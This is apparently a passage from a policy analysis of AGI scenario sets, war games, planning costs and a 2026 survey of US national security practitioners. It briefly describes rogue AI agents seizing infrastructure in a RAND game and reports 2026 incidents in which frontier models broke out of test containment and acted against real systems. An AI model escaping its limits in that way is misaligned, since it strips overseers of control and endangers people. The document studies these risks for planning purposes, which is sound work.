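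If AGI arrived in 2029 and superintelligence only in 2039, China, with a lag of seven months, would have AGI for more than nine of those ten years. Other countries might soon be running open-weight versions. Governments would face mass unemployment among office workers, and rival armies would adopt expert-level AI at different speeds. None of the five scenarios covers such a decade. Precarious Precipice comes closest, but its AI still lacks some key abilities.

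The rule also obscures the period when governments could do the most. Three of the scenarios open with superintelligence already built, when it is too late for the most useful decisions.

Parts of the set are also out of date. In Precarious Precipice, AI agents in 2030 can finish coding tasks that take an expert several hours or days, but Anthropic's best model had already reached that range by the spring of 2026. The organisers' grid also describes a stall as AI in 2030 being similar to AI in 2025, while the text of their report compares it with AI in 2026. AI progressed so quickly in that year that only the later date makes sense.

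### Other sets vary other things

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report, assume that AGI is possible and ask who would gain from it. They cross the number of developers with four geopolitical outcomes to get eight futures:

| Who develops AGI | The US gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
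|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors in a close race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One leading actor | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing (war) |

The Ottawa organisers chose conditions and then worked out the consequences, whereas Pavel and colleagues started from an outcome and looked for the assumptions it would require. This approach comes from assumption-based planning, a RAND method for finding the weak points in a plan. The team chose futures for their impact rather than their probability, and tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. The team warns that the futures may give too much weight to technical factors, because most of the interviewees were AI experts.

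This method works well for testing an optimistic scenario. The coalition of democracies wins only if, among other things, the United States keeps its technical lead, the lead brings real power, allies stay united, and together they deny chips to their rivals. By December 2026 the last condition looked doubtful because Washington had been approving chip sales to China. Pavel and colleagues themselves say it's unclear whether leading in AI will bring a lasting advantage, since a fast follower might get most of the benefits.

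The futures also reflect an American point of view. In Cold War 2, the United States and China end up with roughly equal AGI, which counts as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States has lost its lead. Pavel and colleagues considered a fifth outcome, in which both sides gain at the expense of the rest of the world. They merged it into the first two, though it could be the most important future for countries like Canada or Brazil.

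*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a European set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), gives each scenario two endings. CFG began with 25 factors, kept nine that seemed fairly independent of one another, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One question is whether AI can make the whole process of AI research at least three times as fast, and another is whether the American and Chinese governments have both launched projects of more than $10 billion to win the AI race. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. CFG discarded those that looked inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types.

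Ruling out one pair of answers eliminates a quarter of the grid, or 128 combinations. CFG ruled out an escalating government race without automated AI research, because it thought AI would not become a national security priority until it was speeding up its own development. That is doubtful, since governments can race based on what they expect. CFG also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it considered these futures less useful to policymakers, though not unlikely. The fact that open models always lead to disaster in this set therefore reflects CFG's choices and isn't evidence about open models.

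CFG stopped updating the scenarios in April 2025, and its Plateau scenario shows how quickly such work becomes outdated. In it, AI developers run short of good training data, American investment stalls, and models still make basic reasoning errors in 2026. In reality, an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in autumn 2026. AI progress could still plateau, but at a much higher level than the scenario describes.

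Other institutions build their scenarios around the pace of AI progress. OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) has four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups five scenarios by whether progress slows, continues or rapidly accelerates, then distinguishes them further by other uncertainties, such as how far nations cooperate. Both sets suit a labour or education ministry better than a defence ministry, because they start from what AI can do rather than from who controls it. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) starts instead from competition between the United States and China, and examines how AGI would affect it without judging whether or when AGI will arrive.

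### Testing a strategy

A set of scenarios is of little use until someone tests a plan against it. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, offered a checklist for judging the Pentagon's next defence strategy. It has five problems:

- Wonder weapons: AGI suddenly gives one side a decisive capability, such as a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to strike back.
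- Systemic shifts: AGI changes what makes states strong, for example by helping those who search for weapons more than those who hide them. The states that adopt it best gain most.
- Empowered nonexperts: AGI coaches amateurs through making malware or other dangerous weapons.
- Artificial entities: an AGI acts on its own, outside human control.
- Instability: the race for AGI, or a mistaken belief about who is winning it, leads to war.

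Suppose a government helps its leading companies develop AI as fast as possible and keeps their best models secret. Here is how that strategy might do in two of the Ottawa scenarios, though these judgements are only illustrative.

| Problem | AI Stall | Hypercompetition |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | No effect, as no breakthrough comes | Helps the country keep level, but not win |
| Systemic shifts | Hurts, as secrecy slows adoption by the armed forces and allies | Helps, as falling behind would be disastrous |
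| Empowered nonexperts | Little help, as open models have caught up | Helps, as few people can use the strongest AI |
| Artificial entities | Little effect | Hurts, as haste leaves less time to test controls |
| Instability | Hurts a little, by alarming rivals | Hurts badly, by making war more likely |

The strategy looks poor if AI stalls. If two powers get superintelligence, it protects the country against some dangers but makes others worse. In a later talk with the same title, which the research firm NSI (2025) summarised, Mitre warned that progress on one problem could worsen another. The checklist exposes such conflicts well but can't settle them, because it doesn't weight the problems. A strategy could also pass all five tests without addressing the main threat in Hyperpower, which is that a small group uses AI to rule permanently, perhaps over its own fellow citizens.

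Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort policies by how many scenarios they help in. "No regrets" policies, such as stronger cyber defences, would be useful in most or all of them. A "necessary bet" matters mainly in one scenario. An example is the ability to stop anyone from building superintelligence before there is good evidence that people can control it. They suggest that governments may need to start on both kinds at once because the stakes are so high.

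Some of the policies recommended for different scenarios conflict. For the AI Stall scenario, the recommendation is to remove regulations that slow the adoption of AI. For Precarious Precipice, it is to set international limits on how much of society AI runs, if people are losing their role in decisions. A government could prepare both policies, but it would have to choose which to carry out first.

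### What players do in war games

RAND's "Day After" exercises take two hours and need no preparation. Ten to sixteen players usually act as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players hear about a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future and discuss what to recommend. They then get a second briefing, in which the situation has usually got worse.

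*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a game about one such crisis. Unknown attackers have taken over cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents acting on their own, and that they have spread around the world and begun to seize factories.

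In all four runs, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so the players wanted a faster way to identify an attacker. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. Many doubted that the government could shut down selected robots and vehicles at short notice, or that it knew which ones to shut down.

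The four runs had 50 players, of whom only 17 were current or former government officials. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Only one group consisted entirely of people with government experience. The results are therefore better evidence of how policy researchers think about such a crisis than of what a real cabinet would do.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a game about a different crisis. American intelligence learns that China is starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announces that it has passed a threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for help. Players who mainly feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those more worried about safety were willing to give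 up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising over four years. In this role-playing game about possible AI futures, teams act for rival states and AI companies and respond to one another's moves. Its main lessons are that AI races are destabilising, that avoiding catastrophe takes international cooperation, and that the interests of companies and states are hard to reconcile. These lessons are the reflections of the game's facilitators, who may best remember the sessions that fit their views.

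### What a game can prove

A game can show that a problem exists, and one session may be enough because anyone can check the reasoning afterwards. The conflict between mobilising against China and working with it, for example, is real even if only one group notices it. Smith and colleagues mostly use their games this way, to find the questions officials would ask and the tools and plans they would want.

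A game is much weaker evidence of how often something would happen. Suppose every group in a series made the same choice. Statistics can tell us how low the true share of similar groups making that choice might still be, at 95 percent confidence:

lowest share = 0.05^(1/n)

where n is the number of groups. For four groups the answer is 47 percent, for six it is 61 percent and for 43 it is 93 percent. So even if all four Robot Insurgency groups had agreed on some response, about half of all such groups might choose differently. The formula also assumes that the groups are a random sample and that each faces the same game. RAND picked its players for their experience and changed the scenario slightly between runs.

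The bigger problem is that designers write the crisis, and more sessions wouldn't solve it. If the rules of a game reward speed, the players will race, and 43 sessions will mostly show the effects of those rules. RAND's format also shapes its results. The exercises are meant to find out which capabilities and plans the government lacks, so players naturally ask for them. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists biological surveillance and more intelligence work among the requests. Some of those requests may be excellent, but a game with no budget doesn't show what the players would give up to pay for them.

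Nobody plays China or the rogue AI in the Robot Insurgency exercises, so the exercises can't show how a rival would respond to an American move. Intelligence Rising is better suited to that question if the people playing China understand how China's leaders make decisions.

### Signs of trouble

If every scenario in a set leads to the same advice, the analysts may have a favourite story. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, whose programme exists to promote international governance of AI, recommend international cooperation as the main response to all three of their superintelligence scenarios. They may well be right, but a stronger test would include a future in which cooperation fails. The organisers could have added a sixth scenario based on one the participants suggested, in which a country pretends to destroy its superintelligence under an agreement but secretly keeps using it.

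Leaving out probabilities helps people consider futures they would otherwise dismiss, but it can also lead them to spend too much time on unlikely ones. Four of the workshop's seven discussions were about superintelligence that people can control, which the organisers consider highly unlikely. Suppose the chance of superintelligence by 2030 is 10 percent, the chance that people could control it is 20 percent, and one owner is then as likely as several. Hyperpower and Hypercompetition would each have a 1 percent chance, and Rogue ASI would have 8 percent. The organisers included the controllable versions because some companies and governments are aiming for them. But with even rough numbers, participants would have seen that more than half of their discussions covered only a fifth of the total chance of superintelligence.

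Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who warned that planners mistake the unfamiliar for the improbable. Vivid scenarios can cause the opposite error, because a good story makes a future familiar and readers may then think it more probable than it is. Each added detail makes a scenario less likely. Adding three independent details that each have an even chance of being true makes it one-eighth as likely.

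*AI 2027* shows how this can happen even when the writers are careful. Kokotajlo and his co-authors aimed for predictive accuracy and told one very detailed story with two endings. In November 2025 they added a note to clarify that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI when they published, but their median dates were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2026, then 15 percent in 2027, 12 in 2028, 10 in 2029 and 8 in 2030. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that AGI arrives by the end of that year is only 20 percent, and it doesn't reach 50 percent until the end of 2030. A planner who remembers only the title could expect AGI years before the forecaster's median date.

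Players can also finish a game with the same doctrine they brought to it. In Two Moonshots, a player's advice followed from what that player believed about China and about safety. The Ottawa workshop came close to testing this, because it discussed Hyperpower twice, first with an American owner and then with a Chinese one. Participants saw serious dangers in the American version, including nuclear war, but some also thought the AI might solve all the world's problems. They found no benefits in the Chinese version, and some called it the worst thing that could possibly happen. They did mention breakthroughs in health, but as a clue that China secretly had superintelligence.

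Some of that difference is reasonable, since the United States is Canada's ally and China is an authoritarian state. But a new medicine would cure Canadians whichever country's AI discovered it. A facilitator can look for this kind of bias by asking players to write down their advice before the game and comparing it with what they say afterwards. If nobody has changed their mind, the game has probably measured opinions the players already held. Players would have a better chance of learning something if they played Washington in one session and Beijing in the next.

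## Deciding whether fast self-improvement belongs in official plans

After running its scenarios and games, a ministry still has to decide which of those futures should change what it does. Fast self-improvement is one of the hardest to judge. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20 percent, Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50 percent, and no evidence yet shows who is right. Officials will get further by asking what a plan would achieve, what they would have to spend or give up for it, and which parts have to start early than by asking whether to plan at all, which is the main question in public debate.

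### Pricing a plan

The most a government should pay for a plan is roughly

value = p × L × c

Here p is the chance that fast self-improvement happens during the planning period and does serious harm, L is the loss if nobody has prepared, and c is the share of that loss the plan would prevent. In an invented example where p is 5 percent over five years, L is $10 trillion, and c is 2 percent, the plan is worth $10 billion, or $2 billion a year.

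One billion dollars would easily pay for a planning staff and regular exercises. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment spent about $20 million a year on research, so $1 billion would cover ten research budgets of that size for five years. It would not pay for rebuilding the armed forces around AI. Even a plan that prevented the whole loss would be worth only $500 billion, less than the United States spends on defence in a year.

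Changing one number moves the answer in proportion. Changing all three moves it enormously:

| Number changed | Low figure | Plan is worth | High figure | Plan is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1% | $2 billion | 20% | $40 billion |
| Loss | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $100 trillion | $100 billion |
| Share prevented | 0.1% | $0.5 billion | 10% | $50 billion |
| All three | as above | $10 million | as above | $2 trillion |

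The formula gives a range from $10 million to $2 trillion, which is too wide for a minister to set a budget by, but it helps identify what isn't known. People argue mostly about the chance, but the share prevented matters just as much, and there seem to be no measurements of it for any AI plan. A ministry can also improve that share more easily than the other numbers, for instance by testing the plan in an exercise and fixing what fails.

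The total doesn't show the difference in value between the first things a ministry buys and the last. If spending an extra $3 billion raised the share prevented from 2 to 2.5 percent, the added benefit would be worth only $2.5 billion, so the ministry shouldn't spend it, even if the plan as a whole still looks well worth its cost.

Officials who can't agree on how likely fast self-improvement is can instead calculate how likely it would have to be for a plan to be worth its cost. A $1 billion plan that prevents 2 percent of a $10 trillion loss saves $200 billion if the event happens, so it is worth having if the chance is above one in 200. Judging whether the chance is that high is easier than choosing between 5 and 20 percent.

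### When tiny probabilities mislead

Suppose someone warns of a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 quadrillion, which is more than 800 years of world output. By the same formula, a plan that prevents 2 percent of the loss is worth $2 billion. If the chance is really one in a billion, the plan is worth $2 million. No forecaster can tell those two chances apart, so the plan's estimated value depends on a made-up number. A critic could just as well claim a one-in-a-million chance that the plan itself causes the disaster. Governments can't pay to guard against every such claim, and the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) remark in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments don't worry much about alien invasions.

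Fast self-improvement doesn't obviously belong in the same category as an alien invasion, since even Erdil, the more sceptical of the two forecasters, gives it a 20 percent chance. A very small probability can more easily decide the result in arguments about human extinction, because anyone who counts all future generations can make the loss as large as they like. A planner can guard against this by valuing losses the way the ministry already does for wars and pandemics. The planner can also disregard any result that depends on a probability below about one in a thousand, unless records or a tested model support that estimate.

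Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the 5 percent as well. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they explain that a sound probability comes either from a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or from a precise model, as in poker. AI risk has neither, and estimates of it often differ by orders of magnitude. They are right that 5 percent is a personal judgement, but a ministry that leaves the event out of its plans is also judging, with no better grounds, that the chance is below the break-even point.

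### Reasons to start now

Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that it would be irresponsible for governments to have no plans for AGI or superintelligence, even if the chance of either arriving in the next five years were only five percent. That figure is an illustration, and it covers AGI that arrives slowly as well as quickly. If only half of those cases involved fast self-improvement, the plan in the example above would be worth $5 billion, which is still more than the staff and exercises would cost.

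Governments face many dangers with a five percent probability, as a sceptic might point out, but few of them could cost $10 trillion, and governments already keep plans for pandemics and major wars. The main weakness of the argument is that it supports having a plan but doesn't show how big the plan should be. The Ottawa report also recommends preventing anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. Such a ban would delay any benefits of AGI, so it needs a separate calculation that includes those lost benefits.

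In RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Matan Chorev and Joel Predd argue from history that leaders rarely choose their crises. The September 11 attacks ended George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad. Revolutions in the Arab world pulled Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hopes for a stable relationship with Moscow. In each case, officials could see the underlying trends but had mostly failed to plan for the worst outcomes.

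These examples are all crises that happened. Officials have also worried about many trends that came to little. Kennedy, for example, feared there would be 15 or 20 nuclear powers. A government that prepared fully for the worst version of each trend would waste a lot of effort. But Chorev and Predd mainly want leaders to be ready to adapt their plans, which takes far less effort than preparing fully.

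Timing may be a better reason to start early than either probability or history. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that a lot of preparation can wait. For example, searching for new drugs by hand today has limited value if AI is about to transform drug discovery. But they want governments to start early on preparations that would no longer be possible later.

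Some problems could arrive before any AI is good enough to help with them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to take over a country, and the superintelligence that came later would then belong to that group. Other work takes years, such as negotiating a treaty, and a minister can't learn the subject in the middle of a crisis. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that American and British civil servants who handled sensitive material couldn't easily use the best AI models on sale to the public. A ministry can start fixing this at any time, but the fix won't be immediate.

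A few agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's future resources to a one-in-five chance of all of them. If a government values resources by their square root, so that each additional amount matters less than the one before, the guarantee is worth 0.45 and the gamble 0.2, on a scale where all the resources are worth 1. Once one side has won, it has no reason to share, and it might break an earlier promise to do so. The argument for these agreements is the least secure part of MacAskill and Moorhouse's case, and they admit that making such commitments credible would be very hard.

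They also imagine the twentieth century running at ten times its actual speed. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course. If returns to AI research turn out to be too low for an intelligence explosion, governments will have more time, and they will still benefit from having trained their ministers and given their civil servants better tools.

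### Objections from those who expect slower change

In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (2025), an essay for Foreign Affairs, Horowitz and Kahn argued that talk of AGI went beyond the evidence. The most advanced language models still had many of the weaknesses of 2022, including shallow reasoning, no long-term memory and a tendency to hallucinate. Researchers couldn't agree on what AGI was, so nobody knew what would count as finishing the supposed race. They also argued that great inventions take decades to spread. Nicolaus Otto built his engine in Germany in 1876, but Ford, an American company, became the most prominent early leader in cars through its production methods. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that Washington should treat its competition with China as a marathon and concentrate on putting AI to use.

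The events of 2026 have weakened the part of this argument about AI's limits. A system that solves a Millennium Prize problem doesn't reason shallowly, and METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed makes "not imminent" a less safe assumption. But in September 2026 Tkeshelashvili and colleagues still listed poor adaptability and forgetting old tasks after new training among the limits of current AI.

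The argument about adoption still holds, since armies and ministries still need years to absorb new tools, but it doesn't count against a modest plan. Horowitz and Kahn write that officials needn't stop thinking about AGI, and object only to pursuing it at the expense of practical uses. In the example, they would oppose spending the $500 billion, but their essay doesn't rule out spending $1 billion.

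Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world about as gradually as electricity did, with people remaining in control. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarises their view that AGI isn't a clear threshold anyone could act on. For policy, their main worry is that defences against superintelligence conflict with defences against ordinary misuse, so a compromise could fail at both. If AI might escape control, it is safer to have a few developers under close watch, but if the main danger is people misusing AI, it is safer to spread good AI widely among defenders and avoid concentrating power.

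They therefore recommend steps that help in either case, such as early warning systems, more technical expertise in government, mandatory accident reporting, and legal protection for whistleblowers. They also want governments to be more prepared to change course if AI takes a different path. Most of this would also fit into a plan for fast self-improvement, so the disagreement is narrower than it appears from the titles.

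The disagreement widens again over restrictions on AI companies. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that controls on who may have powerful AI would have serious drawbacks and gain only a few months, because rivals and open-weight models catch up so quickly. That is a good argument if progress stays fairly steady, but if it doesn't, a few months could be most of the time a government has to respond. In the earlier calculation with strong returns to research, a seven-month lead grew into a fourteenfold advantage. The claim that a few months don't matter therefore assumes that fast self-improvement isn't happening, so it can't justify ignoring that possibility.

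Their alternative, resilience, means making hospitals, power grids and laboratories better able to withstand attacks and recover from them. Building resilience also takes years, and they admit that the US federal government isn't good at this kind of work. So anyone who prefers resilience has as much reason to start early as MacAskill and Moorhouse do.

Events in the summer of 2026 also tested Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 argument about control, that a system which badly misread its instructions would fail in low-stakes settings long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe several incidents, disclosed in July and August 2026, in which frontier models broke out of the limits set for them and acted against real systems. Several of these happened during tests, where Narayanan and Kapoor expected such failures to appear. But the tests were supposed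 to be contained and weren't, so an early failure may do more harm than their argument allows for.

### Objections from neglect and from fear of a race

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thinks that waiting for AGI gives officials an excuse to do nothing about the AI they have. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, recorded in July 2025, he calls AI "spiky" because it advances quickly at some tasks and slowly at others, and says that AGI won't arrive like a messiah and sweep everything else away. His main example is software security. Whoever first uses AI to find flaws can fix their own systems before an enemy attacks, but that advantage soon expires. He compares relying on a future AGI to the early belief that nuclear weapons had made strong conventional forces unnecessary.

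The usual reply is that a ministry can do both. Danzig more or less agrees, since he regards expertise, good relations with AI companies and practice at adopting new tools as the best preparation for whatever comes later. His interviewer Teddy Collins, who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, raised the harder point that a bureaucracy has limited capacity. An extra $2 billion a year doesn't quickly produce people who understand both AI and defence. If a ministry has thirty such people and moves ten to AGI work, its other AI projects lose a third of their experts.

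The summer's incidents strengthened Danzig's case by showing that existing models can carry out a hacking attack from start to finish. A defence ministry should therefore give repairing its own networks priority over studying superintelligence.

A stronger objection to the arithmetic is that planning for a race could start one. CNAS (2025) reports that a race has already been sparked by the idea that whoever gets AGI first will have a permanent advantage. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says that technology executives, investors, foundations and research institutes shaped the Biden administration's fixation on beating China. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) recounts how the White House under President Trump cancelled basic safety reporting for AI companies and then published an action plan called "Winning the Race". Kannegieter, writing in Lawfare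 in 2024, compares this kind of thinking to the domino theory, which helped lead the United States into the Vietnam War.

Even a slight push towards a race would cancel the plan's benefit in the example. The plan prevents 2 percent of the loss, so the country would be no better off if the chance of the event rose from 5 percent to 5.1 percent, a change too small for anyone to detect.

Whether a plan for fast self-improvement gives China a reason to speed up its own AI development depends largely on what the plan contains. A secret programme to reach superintelligence first would give it a very good reason, while preparing to contact Beijing in a crisis or deciding who may order a data centre to shut down would give it little. A rival can't always tell from outside which kind of plan a government has, which is a reason to publish the harmless parts. However, general staffs have always kept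 plans for wars they hoped to avoid, and their rivals expect them to.

Events in 2026 have not resolved this objection. In August, CNAS (2026) found that AGI was rising among Beijing's AI priorities but was not yet the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. China may be reacting to American policy, AI progress, or both.

### Three doctrines behind the recommendations

People who read the same evidence often give governments opposite advice. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' statements by what the experts expect. The last column of the table lists what each doctrine would imply for a ministry.

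| Doctrine | Will AI soon overturn the balance of power? | Will people stay in control? | What the ministry would plan for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Yes, in favour of whoever gets superintelligence first | Yes | Winning, or stopping a rival from winning |
| Extinction | Yes | No | An international halt to superintelligence |
| Replacement | No, though AI will do much of the work people do now | Mostly | Adoption, unemployment, fraud and propaganda |

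Aschenbrenner, who expects a lead of months to be decisive, belongs to the dominance school. Horowitz and Kahn are close to the replacement school. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed deterrence by sabotage, combine the first two schools.

Under both the dominance and extinction views, AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. Evidence for fast self-improvement would therefore count against the replacement view, but it wouldn't help a planner choose between racing, which follows from dominance, and stopping, which follows from extinction. Even a government certain that an intelligence explosion was coming would need separate evidence about whether people could control the result before it could make that choice.

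A planner who can't choose among the three doctrines can look for measures that do reasonably well under all of them. Suppose a ministry gives dominance and extinction a 20 percent chance each of being right, and replacement 60 percent. With invented scores, speeding up the national AI programme gets 5 if dominance is right, −10 if extinction is right and 1 if replacement is right, for a weighted average of −0.4. Better protection against theft of AI models gets 3, 2 and 0.5, for an average of 1.3. If the ministry moves ten percentage points from extinction to dominance, the average for speeding up rises to 1.1 and the average for protection to 1.4. A small change of opinion can therefore reverse the advice on speeding up while barely affecting the advice on protection.

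Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries aren't sharp and that many experts hedge. One of the four, Andrea Miotti, leads ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence. The scheme also has no obvious place for an outcome that looked fairly likely in the balance-of-power analysis, in which self-improvement makes one country very rich but leaves its rivals' nuclear weapons intact. CNAS points towards that outcome in arguing that AGI wouldn't automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and power at a tolerable cost.

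### What national security practitioners expect

In a survey for the Institute for Security and Technology, which ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked 111 people who work on national security what they expect. Eighty-seven percent were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' service. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the subject, supported the work.

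| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AGI-like systems appear? | Median 2032; 80 percent said by 2035 |
| When will AGI give way to superintelligence? | Median 2038; twenty people said never |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33 percent; the middle half ranged from 15 to 75 percent |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26 percent of respondents said 10 percent or more |
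| How much catastrophic risk should society accept for the benefits of leading in AI? | 35 percent said less than 1 percent; 26 percent said 5 percent or more; 24 percent were too uncertain to say |

The forecast dates support planning for AGI more strongly than planning for fast self-improvement. The median gap between AGI and superintelligence was five years, though the Ottawa report warns that the transition could be very rapid. Most of these practitioners seem to expect AI to become superhuman slowly enough to give governments a full term of office to respond. They answered before METR published its findings on Anthropic, and some might now predict a shorter gap.

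The figure of 33 percent is hard to interpret. Only about a quarter of respondents gave a catastrophe at least a 10 percent chance, so many must think that AI can be outside human control without killing millions. A single escaped software agent might count as AI outside human control. If it does, the event arguably happened within weeks, because OpenAI disclosed one of the summer's incidents six days after the survey closed.

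Of the 56 people who gave usable answers about both the risk of catastrophe and the level of risk they consider acceptable, 34 (61 percent) put the risk at or above their limit. About 25 of them placed it in a higher range than their limit. The other 9 placed it in the same range, so they may actually think the risk is below their limit. The remaining 22 people placed it in a lower range. In the report's foreword, Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner describe the group at or above their limit as a majority of respondents, but it makes up less than a third of the full sample.

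The sample also leans towards people who take AI seriously. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues invited 350 people through their own professional networks and participants' suggestions, and those with no interest in AI were probably less likely to spend up to 50 minutes on the questions. All the respondents were based in the United States. The survey is a useful record of what these officials and experts believed, and those beliefs will affect how they behave in a crisis, but it isn't evidence about whether AI research can accelerate itself.

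Some respondents rejected AGI and superintelligence as a basis for policy. One wrote that the armed forces could improve their capabilities without judging how likely AGI is. This is true of many improvements, but some decisions depend on that judgment, such as whether to seek an agreement with China before either side has won.

### Four ways to put a scenario into a plan

A ministry can include a future without betting on it. *Radical Optionality* recommends something similar for AI in general, arguing that governments should build up their capacity to act while they are still uncertain. In practice there are four forms, which commit a government to very different amounts of money and effort:

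| Form | What the ministry does | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline assumption | Sets budgets and forces as if the event will happen | The event is likely, or a wrong guess costs little |
| Contingency branch | Prepares decisions, legal powers and equipment for use if it happens | The event is uncertain but would move too fast for improvisation |
| Stress test | Checks existing plans against the event and repairs the weak points | The event could ruin something expensive and long-lived |
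| Watch item | Makes an official responsible for following the evidence and reporting on fixed dates | More evidence should arrive before a decision is due |

The asteroid YR4 is a good example of a watch item. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. More observations settled the matter, and nobody had to build a defence. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to describe risks that may turn out to be zero once people learn more. Whether AI research can accelerate itself is partly a question of this kind, so better measurements are worth paying for. But watching is not enough on its own. The asteroid was seven years away, while the evidence on self-improvement might become clear only when a government has a few months left. Respondents in the survey also split 39 percent to 39 percent on whether reliable warning signs would come before AGI.

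A stress test is useful for a navy ordering warships that will still be at sea in the 2050s. Its planners would ask how the ships would fare if AI made them much cheaper to detect by 2040. They might keep the order but leave more room for new electronics, or split it into two batches so that a later government can cancel the second. These changes cost a small fraction of the ships' price and make sense even if AI progress stalls.

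Fast self-improvement fits best in official plans as a contingency. It is likely enough to justify paying for preparation, and it could happen too quickly for ministers to start from nothing. The preparation should include the work that takes longest, such as drafting legal powers, clearing officials to see company secrets, and agreeing with allies on who calls whom. A large country might spend a few hundred million dollars a year on this. A small one could do the legal and diplomatic work with a dozen people and use an ally's technical assessments.

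Fast self-improvement doesn't yet belong in the baseline for official plans. A government that bought forces for a world of superintelligence by 2030 would waste most of the money if the sceptics were right, and it might alarm its rivals in the meantime. It would also be a mistake to assume that AI stays at its 2025 level, since AI has already passed that level. A sensible middle course is to assume that progress continues at about the recent pace, and to put that assumption in writing so that others can challenge it.

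Contingency branches tend to grow because they acquire staff, contractors and supporters in the legislature. Kannegieter points out that even a ten-year delay in the arrival of superintelligence would change what governments should do about it. A ministry can allow for such a delay by giving the branch an expiry date, perhaps two years away, and requiring its supporters to justify it again with the evidence available then.

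## What governments have written into their plans

In December 2025 the United States passed a law requiring the Pentagon to prepare for AGI. Six months later President Trump issued a memorandum on how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should use AI. Neither text mentions AI that speeds up its own development. Government statements also differ in who must obey them. A law can set a deadline that officials must meet, while a president's remark to reporters binds nobody, even if it's a better guide to policy.

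### The law that names AGI

The instruction is in U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025). The NDAA, or National Defense Authorization Act, is the law in which Congress sets defence policy each year. Section 1535 told the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. Its other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, the officials in charge of research, intelligence, buying and budgets, and the chief digital and AI officer. They must meet at least once every three months, and they have six duties:

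- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, up to and including AGI
- analyse where AI is heading over several time horizons, including the technologies that could make AGI possible
- assess where adversaries are taking AI, including any attempt to develop AGI
- analyse how advanced AI in the Pentagon's own networks would affect commanders
- write a strategy for adopting and overseeing such AI, with ways for people to override it, estimates of cost and staff, and measurable goals
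- analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI, and develop defences

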